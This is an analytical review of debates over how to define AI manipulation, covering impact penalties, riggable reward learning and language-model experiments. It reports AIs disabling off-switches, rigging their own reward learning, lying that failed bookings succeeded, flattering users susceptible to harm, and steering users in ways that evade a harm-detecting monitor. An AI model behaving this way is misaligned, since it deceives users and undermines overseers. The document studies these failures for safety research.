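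The reply, evidently Armstrong's, was that the second AI would have to write these instructions without knowing what the person had memorised. He conceded that the trick could work if the person was able and willing to use it, but said it would be brittle because both AIs would need to know the exact sequence of objects. Designers might break it by making each AI less certain about the other. He did not know whether memorised codes would work better than something like real understanding when there were more than a billion possible questions.

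A second criticism is more relevant to manipulation. A commenter on the other copy of *True understanding comes from passing exams* pointed out that most differences between the AI's old and new beliefs might be insignificant to people. Someone could do well on a thorough set of questions and still miss the differences that mattered most. Armstrong agreed that this was a problem and said he was thinking about it. In the slot machine example, a person who has seen results only from the second machine could answer many questions about that machine correctly but give the wrong answer when asked which machine is better. If that is one question among a billion, a wrong answer barely counts against the AI. To give the question more weight, the designers must know what the person is trying to decide.

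The exam also measures only the result, so a student would still pass if an AI taught the subject well but changed the student's loyalties along the way. One reader noted that the scheme seems to assume some separate safeguard against an AI that alters the person's mind "in some terrible way". The exam's inability to detect such changes is presumably why Armstrong called explanation definable but doubted that explanation without manipulation could be defined.

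Leyton-Brown and Shoham later proposed a similar test for people and machines in *Understanding Understanding* (2024). They judge whether a person or machine understands a subject by how well it answers questions within a stated scope. The test allows some wrong answers and some "I don't know"s, but no ridiculous answers. The ban on ridiculous answers would catch some failures that an average score hides. Somebody still has to set the scope and decide which answers are ridiculous.

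### Asking people what they want

The post is about telling manipulation from explanation. A commenter extended the problem to value learning itself, saying it is hard to separate manipulation even from "just asking the human about preferences". If that is right, an AI cannot avoid the problem by asking questions instead of giving opinions.

The commenter thought manipulation through false understanding was easier to deal with, because designers might test a person's understanding by checking how well the person can predict things. Manipulating the relations between parts of a person's mind seemed subtler and harder to deal with. On this view, a person's values come from several competing parts, and an AI could explain to one part how the others work, or draw the person's attention to some parts and not others.

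Suppose an AI is trying to find out whether someone wants to take a job abroad. It could ask how their parents would manage without them, or whether at sixty they will regret having stayed at home. Neither question asserts anything, so neither can be tested for truth. The person may answer both sincerely, and the answers may support opposite choices. An AI aiming for a particular answer could get it by choosing which question to ask, much as the valet in Armstrong's earlier example could influence the will by choosing the photographs.

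The commenter suspected that the problem has no fully general solution. As a practical measure, they suggested that the AI first learn a rough model of what people approve of, then use that model to limit which explanations and questions it may use. Armstrong agreed, saying that such things are "not fully value agnostic" but do not require a full account of human values.

This means value learning would start with a rough model, and the questions would come afterwards. Neither of them said how to build the first model. Armstrong's own theorem implies that data on behaviour alone would not be enough, so the designers would have to supply some normative assumptions. Mistakes in the model could also go uncorrected, because if it leaves out one of a person's concerns, the AI may never ask the question that would reveal that concern.

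### Low impact without values

Armstrong ended the post by comparing manipulation to impact. Researchers had tried to design AIs that do a task and change little else, and he thought this was impossible in full generality without drawing on human values. When a commenter asked why, Armstrong said his view rested more on experience than on a full formal argument, but he sketched one. For any AI that does something useful and has little impact by human standards, there is some utility function, however contrived, under which the useful thing is the worst and most momentous act possible.

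The commenter replied that this "seems to prove too much". By the same reasoning, the commenter argued, no AI could be friendly, since some utility function ranks whatever a friendly AI does as the worst possible outcome. Armstrong answered that by "friendly" he meant friendly to humans, which nobody can define without human values, and that he was making the same claim about low impact. The commenter then proposed that an AI should have low impact according to most *reasonable* utility functions, and Armstrong said that defining "reasonable" requires some human values.

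Armstrong expanded on this soon afterwards in *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* (2019). In his example, an AI can turn on a coloured light or start a nuclear war. Starting the war is the low-impact choice under a utility function that gives yellow lights an astronomically bad score. Everyone would call that function stupid, but Armstrong's point was that designers have to tell the AI which functions are stupid. They also have to tell it that vases matter and that the air currents in a room do not. He argued that this is easier than defining a friendly AI, because people who disagree about morality mostly agree about things like vases.

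The commenter on the 2019 post had a specific alternative in mind, attainable utility preservation. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give an agent its main reward function R and a set of auxiliary ones. For each auxiliary function i, Qᵢ(s, a) is how much of that reward the agent could expect to collect if it took action a in situation s and pursued that reward from then on. The agent pays a penalty for any action that changes these amounts, compared with doing nothing (∅):

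Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent then maximises R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a)/Scale(s), where λ sets how cautious it is and Scale keeps the penalty in proportion. The penalty counts gains in the agent's ability to pursue goals as well as losses. If it counted only losses, an agent could avoid being switched off without penalty, since staying on makes it better able to pursue almost any goal.

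Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. In each, the agent could cause one side effect, such as permanently pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person or disabling its own off-switch. They generated the auxiliary reward functions at random, so these contained no information about what people want, yet five of them were enough to produce cautious behaviour. The full version of the method, which planned several steps ahead with a perfect model of its world, avoided all five side effects. A simpler version, which did not plan ahead, avoided all but disabling the off-switch. An ordinary learner avoided two.

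This is the best evidence against Armstrong in the exchange, but human judgment had already shaped the grids. The random functions scored the states of each world, which recorded crates, people and vases but no air currents. Armstrong had warned in *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* that a model's assumptions can conceal a designer's choice of what matters. Turner replied in a later discussion that in more realistic settings the functions would score the agent's sensory inputs, so nobody would have to decide which molecules count.

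The commenter also pointed out that designers choose the auxiliary functions and need not include contrived ones. A function that rewards the agent for being switched on might be enough. Turner makes a related argument on his website, TurnTrout, about events such as a meteor strike, which would affect agents with almost any goal. The few agents it would not affect are contrived in a technical sense. This is a good reason to expect that an AI can avoid catastrophes without knowing much about human values, but a weaker reason to expect it to avoid breaking a vase, since that has no effect on whether the AI is switched on.

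In August 2019 Armstrong used a smaller example, a robot that can kick a bucket of water into a pool. This is harmless unless somebody cares about the water in the bucket, so only human preferences distinguish the two cases. Turner replied that the robot could walk around the bucket, and that the method was meant to stop an AI from taking power away from people, not to work out what they value. Armstrong objected that the robot sometimes has to kick the bucket, and that an AI that avoids everything some utility function would count as a disaster will never act.

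Another participant thought that being value-agnostic was not very important in itself, as long as an impact measure is easier to build than a full account of human values. For example, an AI might infer from an intact vase in a room that people have been taking care not to break it. Armstrong could accept this view, since his post had called simplified preferences sufficient. Turner remained fairly optimistic, and later wrote on TurnTrout that he saw a 65% probability that some version of the method solves the problem of side effects for a very wide range of real tasks, for AIs below human level.

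Even if the method worked completely, it would not prevent most manipulation. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that the method protects the agent's own options, not other people's. It would penalise an AI for talking the billionaire into leaving it his fortune, because the money would let the AI do far more than before, but would hardly penalise it for talking him into favouring one grandnephew over another.

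## Definitions of manipulation by motive, baseline and causal influence

The commenters on the 2019 post mostly tried to distinguish manipulation from explanation by what a speaker says and what the listener learns. Other proposals are based on the AI's aim, whether it can influence what it learns about people's values, or how much it changes people compared with how they would have been without it.

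### What the AI is trying to achieve

In the comments on *The limits of corrigibility*, Christiano explained why he would judge an AI by what it is trying to achieve. Suppose his AI has a conversation with him in order to make him value X. If asked whether he wanted his AI to do that without his knowledge, he would say no, however pleasant the conversation was.

Christiano proposed a test in which the user asks the AI what it is trying to achieve. If it answers that it wants the user to believe X, the user says that they don't endorse this kind of influence, and the AI changes its behaviour. If it gives a misleading answer, the user asks related questions and looks for inconsistencies. The AI could keep its answers consistent only by building "an elaborate web of lies", which is a far more blatant failure than slanting a conversation. Christiano hoped that questioning would replace a blurry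 distinction with a sharp one, between an AI that is open to correction and one that is working hard to deceive its user.

Rohin Shah applied the same idea to the billionaire who wants his valet to teach him about charities. The valet may draw the billionaire's attention to administrative costs because the billionaire is frugal, but not because this would make the charities easier for the valet to assess. Ideally, the valet would list the ways he could persuade the billionaire and ask which ones the billionaire would endorse. Shah accepted that nobody had a good definition of an AI's motivation or a good way to test for bad motivations, but he thought the problem was tractable.

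This definition depends on human values, because it depends on which kinds of influence the user endorses. But the user can identify those by answering questions, which requires much less information than a full account of what the user wants.

Armstrong thought this was better than any version of corrigibility he had seen. He objected that it doesn't help when the AI has to work out preferences the user hasn't formed yet, and that true answers can mislead. For example, a valet who was skewing a billionaire's will could say that he was trying to let the billionaire write it to the best of his abilities, and this "wouldn't even be a lie".

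Wei Dai, another commenter, described a case in which nobody has a bad motive. An AI tells its user that, on its best understanding of moral philosophy, the user probably ought to value X, and offers to set out the most important arguments for and against. The AI is honest, but it gives some kinds of argument too much weight, and its efforts to be clear also make it very convincing. The user can ask whatever they like, receive honest answers and still end up with the wrong values. Under Christiano's test, the AI is mistaken rather than manipulative, and most people would say the same of a sincere but misguided teacher. Banning manipulation may therefore not be enough to protect people's values.

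Dai also asked whether the AI answers to the user as they were at the start or as they are now. Christiano expected corrigibility to have a "basin of attraction", meaning that a roughly corrigible AI would help its user to correct it and so become more corrigible. Dai saw no such basin if the AI answers to the original user, because nothing would push the AI back once it had talked the user into X. If it answers to the current user, Dai thought the basin exists but the AI can move it by influencing the user.

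Christiano held that the AI should change users' values only in the way they currently want, so that they are no worse off than if they had reflected in the normal way. Dai replied that small errors about what the user wants could grow into large changes, and that many users have only a vague idea of how they want their values to develop. Christiano agreed that these were open problems but considered them less urgent than corrigibility. He thought it plausible that social changes of the last few centuries, such as compulsory schooling and weaker family ties, had done more than AI will to change people's values in ways they don't endorse.

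### Whether the AI can influence what it learns

Armstrong worked on a definition of manipulation that does not refer to motives. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong and three researchers at DeepMind, including Leike, studied an agent that learns its reward function while acting on it. Such an agent may steer the learning towards whichever reward is easiest to earn.

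In their model, a history h is everything the agent has done and observed by the end. A learning process ρ takes a complete history and gives each possible reward function a probability, P(R | h, ρ). The agent does not know which environment μ it is in, but its observations make some environments more likely than others. Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions:

- A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on the environment. Some rule η must give each reward function a probability in each environment, such that P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h). The agent can find out which environment it is in, but cannot change what that environment implies about its reward.
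- A process is *unriggable* if the agent's expected reward function, the average of the candidates weighted by their probabilities, is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Evidence may change the agent's mind, but no policy changes it in a direction the agent could predict.

Armstrong illustrated the second condition with a coin in *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post about the paper. Heads means one reward function is correct, and tails means another is. An agent that looks at the coin becomes certain, but is equally likely to end up with either reward. An agent that doesn't look stays at 50–50. The average is the same whether or not the agent looks, so the process is unriggable. If the agent can also set the coin to heads, it can choose its own reward, and the process is riggable. In both versions the agent starts with a prior and updates on what it sees, so doing this is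 not enough to make a process count as learning.

An unriggable process can still go wrong. In an example from the paper, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent may swap the rewards but not the sides. Each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

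As described, this process is influenceable, because the same toss leads to different rewards depending on what the agent did. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and Armstrong and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected rewards, and hence the same best policy. For the chess player, this set would include odd worlds where the toss comes out differently if the agent swaps. An uninfluenceable process can therefore still reward losing on purpose if the rule connecting worlds to rewards is strange enough.

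The paper also includes a small simulation of a child asking its parents which career to follow. Collecting some money earns 10 points if the right career is banking, collecting a stethoscope earns 1 if it is medicine, and each step loses 0.1 points. Either parent's answer determines which career is right. When the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", it avoided asking them. It stayed 50–50 between the two careers and took the money, for a nominal score of 4.9. By the parents' standard it scored −0.1, when it could have scored 0.9. An AI that learns by asking questions can therefore corrupt the learning process by avoiding them.

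The paper's remedy is to define the reward by what would have happened without the AI. Suppose an AI must maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if the AI had never been switched on. It can still put its own note in the envelope, but doing so gives it no information about what the person would have written. In the simulation, an agent whose reward depended on what the mother would have said went straight to the stethoscope.

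Neither condition mentions human values, so both are value-agnostic. But they only define manipulation of the learning process, and someone still has to choose the rule that turns facts into rewards. In another of Armstrong's examples, an AI has to find out whether people prefer cake or death by asking one of two guards, one of whom always lies. If it picks a guard at random and believes the answer, it satisfies both conditions but may learn to give people death. The rule for turning answers into rewards is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described.

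A commenter on the post gave an example in which a safe learning process fails to protect the person. An AI is certain from the start that its reward is how much its teacher smiles. Nothing can influence that belief, so the process is unriggable, but the AI has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that makes people smile.

Unriggability also conflicts with corrigibility. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as a parent and as asking.

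### What the person would otherwise have valued

In 2024, the AI safety researcher Max Harms suggested a stopgap that penalises an AI for the difference between a person's values and what they would be if the AI did nothing. Harms conceded that this also penalises good advice. He wrote that it would discourage even actions "as benign as talking about the history of philosophy", as quoted by Byrnes (2026) in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*.

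Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI with brain-like motivations, thought the problem was worse, because plain facts also change what people want. Harms answered that he meant terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. In his view, an AI may change his plan to go to a shop by telling him it is closed, but it should not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated his objection, but still did not know how to give an AI such an abstract goal.

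To apply this baseline, the AI must tell a change of values from a change of plans, though nobody has to decide which values are good. Suppose someone gives up pork after hearing the stories. They may have come to care more about pigs, or they may always have cared about suffering and only now learned how much pigs suffer. The baseline forbids the stories only in the first case, and Armstrong's theorem implies that behaviour alone cannot show which case applies.

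Byrnes also considered a different baseline, the conclusions that the person would reach with unlimited time and good conditions for reflection. Pushing them towards those conclusions would count as counsel and pushing them away as manipulation. This baseline resembles the long deliberation that Krueger discussed with Armstrong, and it brings all of the person's values into the definition. Byrnes wondered whether such reflection has a well-defined result, and whether someone who reflected for infinite time would go mad.

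A commenter described, with low confidence, a related idea from the Alignment Research Center. The AI considers the future self that a person would become under each action open to it, and it acts only if those future selves approve on the whole. For example, it would not show an advertisement that makes anyone who sees it want a world full of paperclips, because the future self who saw it would be pleased but nearly all the others would be horrified. However, someone has to decide how much weight each future self gets. The commenter also expected the scheme to work badly for very superintelligent AIs if it relied only on future humans.

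### Whether a useful definition exists

After reviewing these and other approaches, Byrnes guessed that manipulation has no "True Name", or at least none useful for alignment. By "True Name" he meant a definition robust enough to build into an AI's motivation without the AI finding a way around it. He was writing about brain-like AI and declined to comment on language models.

Byrnes traced the difficulty to intuitions about free will. If Bob deceives someone about what a button does and they press it, people feel that the press came from Bob's will and not that person's. This intuition treats a person's will as the start of the chain of causes. But everyone's desires have causes, including their biology and surroundings, and an AI that understood people well would see its own influence as another cause. Byrnes doubted that the idea of manipulation would restrain such an AI. He added that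 "counsel" and "manipulation" partly express approval and disapproval, which is why people write books called *How to Win Friends and Influence People* and not *How to Manipulate People into Liking You*.

One reader answered that Bob's trick can be described without free will. Bob spreads falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give someone false beliefs, and that person acts on them in a way that serves Bob's preferences. This is a workable definition of deception, but it doesn't cover Krueger's slot machines, where the player's beliefs become more accurate.

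Byrnes saw a lot in favour of another approach, letting the AI provide information but giving it no stake in what people end up wanting. He rejected it because he thinks the most important use of advanced AI will be to discover surprising truths, particularly about AI safety, and explain them. A good explainer notices where the listener is confused and looks for a better way to put the point, so it has to care what the listener ends up believing. Since beliefs and desires affect each other, it will also influence what the listener wants. Byrnes therefore thinks an AI can't explain things without aiming at people's mental states, which Armstrong had treated as a hazard.

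Another reader suggested that the AI could aim for people to understand the evidence and arguments fully, without aiming for any conclusion. If people understood an argument but dismissed it because of some bias, the AI would not push further. This answers much of Byrnes's objection, because a teacher can work hard to make an argument clear without minding whether the class agrees with it. But the proposal doesn't settle which arguments to explain when time is short, and that choice can determine what people conclude. It also doesn't help with Dai's honest but biased adviser, since, as someone else in the thread observed, a sincere conspiracy theorist also wants people to understand.

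John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued that a definition of manipulation does exist. A general intelligence probably solves problems by splitting them into smaller ones that different parts of it handle. A part could often do its own job more easily by taking over another part and redirecting it. If the parts did this all the time, the system could not solve anything complicated. Any working general intelligence must therefore have some way to stop its parts from manipulating one another, and Wentworth guessed that different systems would converge on the same one. He admitted that the argument was "frustratingly non-constructive", since it leaves the solution unknown.

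Byrnes replied with the example of a wet sweater that he wants to wear in ten minutes. The fastest way to dry it is on the highest heat, but that would shrink it. He doesn't do this, because his wish to look nice stays at the back of his mind while he thinks about drying. On this view, no separate part needs restraining. Someone, evidently Wentworth, replied that people do get caught up in a subgoal and forget its purpose. Byrnes answered that they usually notice the failure later and learn from it.

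Even if Wentworth is right about minds, his argument may not apply to an AI and its user. The parts of one mind serve a common goal, and redirecting a part counts as interference because it hinders that goal. An AI and a person may have no common goal, and the person's own goals may be unsettled, like the billionaire's views about charity. To apply the same standard, one would first have to specify the person's goals.

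### Experiments with language models

Researchers who want to measure manipulation in existing systems have to do so before this dispute is settled. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, to earn a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. In the four settings, users asked for therapy-like support, help with a booking, advice about a risky action, or views on politics.

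The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, and it said that failed bookings had succeeded. In the therapy setting, the researchers then made most users reward good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while treating everyone else properly.

The researchers call a user "gameable" if harmful means can win that user's approval. This definition depends on a judgement of harm, which the researchers made when they designed the settings and GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, applied when scoring most of the results. When they used the same model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings. It learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New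 York. This subtler steering, which GPT-4o-mini often failed to detect, is a small example of what Armstrong feared would result from a list of forbidden methods.

The experiment also bears on Christiano's questioning test. Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning privately before answering. In that reasoning, the model nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and when asked afterwards it defended the advice as harmless. A user who asked it what it was trying to achieve would probably have received a similarly reassuring reply. However, nobody had trained this model to report its aims honestly, and written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answers.

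*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, whereas the study described above involved no real users. The conversations covered public policy, investments and food supplements. The researchers define manipulation by its process, as influence that deliberately gets around or weakens a person's capacity to reason. To measure it, they counted eight cues, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency. They chose the cues after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics.

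The model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one condition, the researchers instructed it to use manipulative cues. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. A third group of participants read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model. The researchers checked a language model's ratings against those of crowd workers and experts, then used it to search the policy conversations for manipulative cues. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses when the model had been told to use them and in 8.8% when it had been given only the goal.

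More manipulation did not reliably lead to more success. In the policy conversations, both versions of the model changed people's beliefs more than the cards did, but the two versions did not differ significantly. In the investment task, the version told to manipulate did better on one of four measures. It also had an advantage in the health task, where the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs people already held. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs, while disparaging other groups was associated with more.

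The cues and the changes of belief each capture only part of what people mean by manipulation. An appeal to fear may be a fair warning, and Akbulut and colleagues call their second measure "persuasive efficacy" because it also counts people who changed their minds for good reasons. The policy results partly support Armstrong's doubts about banning particular practices, since the model was about as persuasive when it used far fewer of them. The eight cues are not enough to determine whether it was still manipulating people in the other nine-tenths of its responses, where the judge found no cue.
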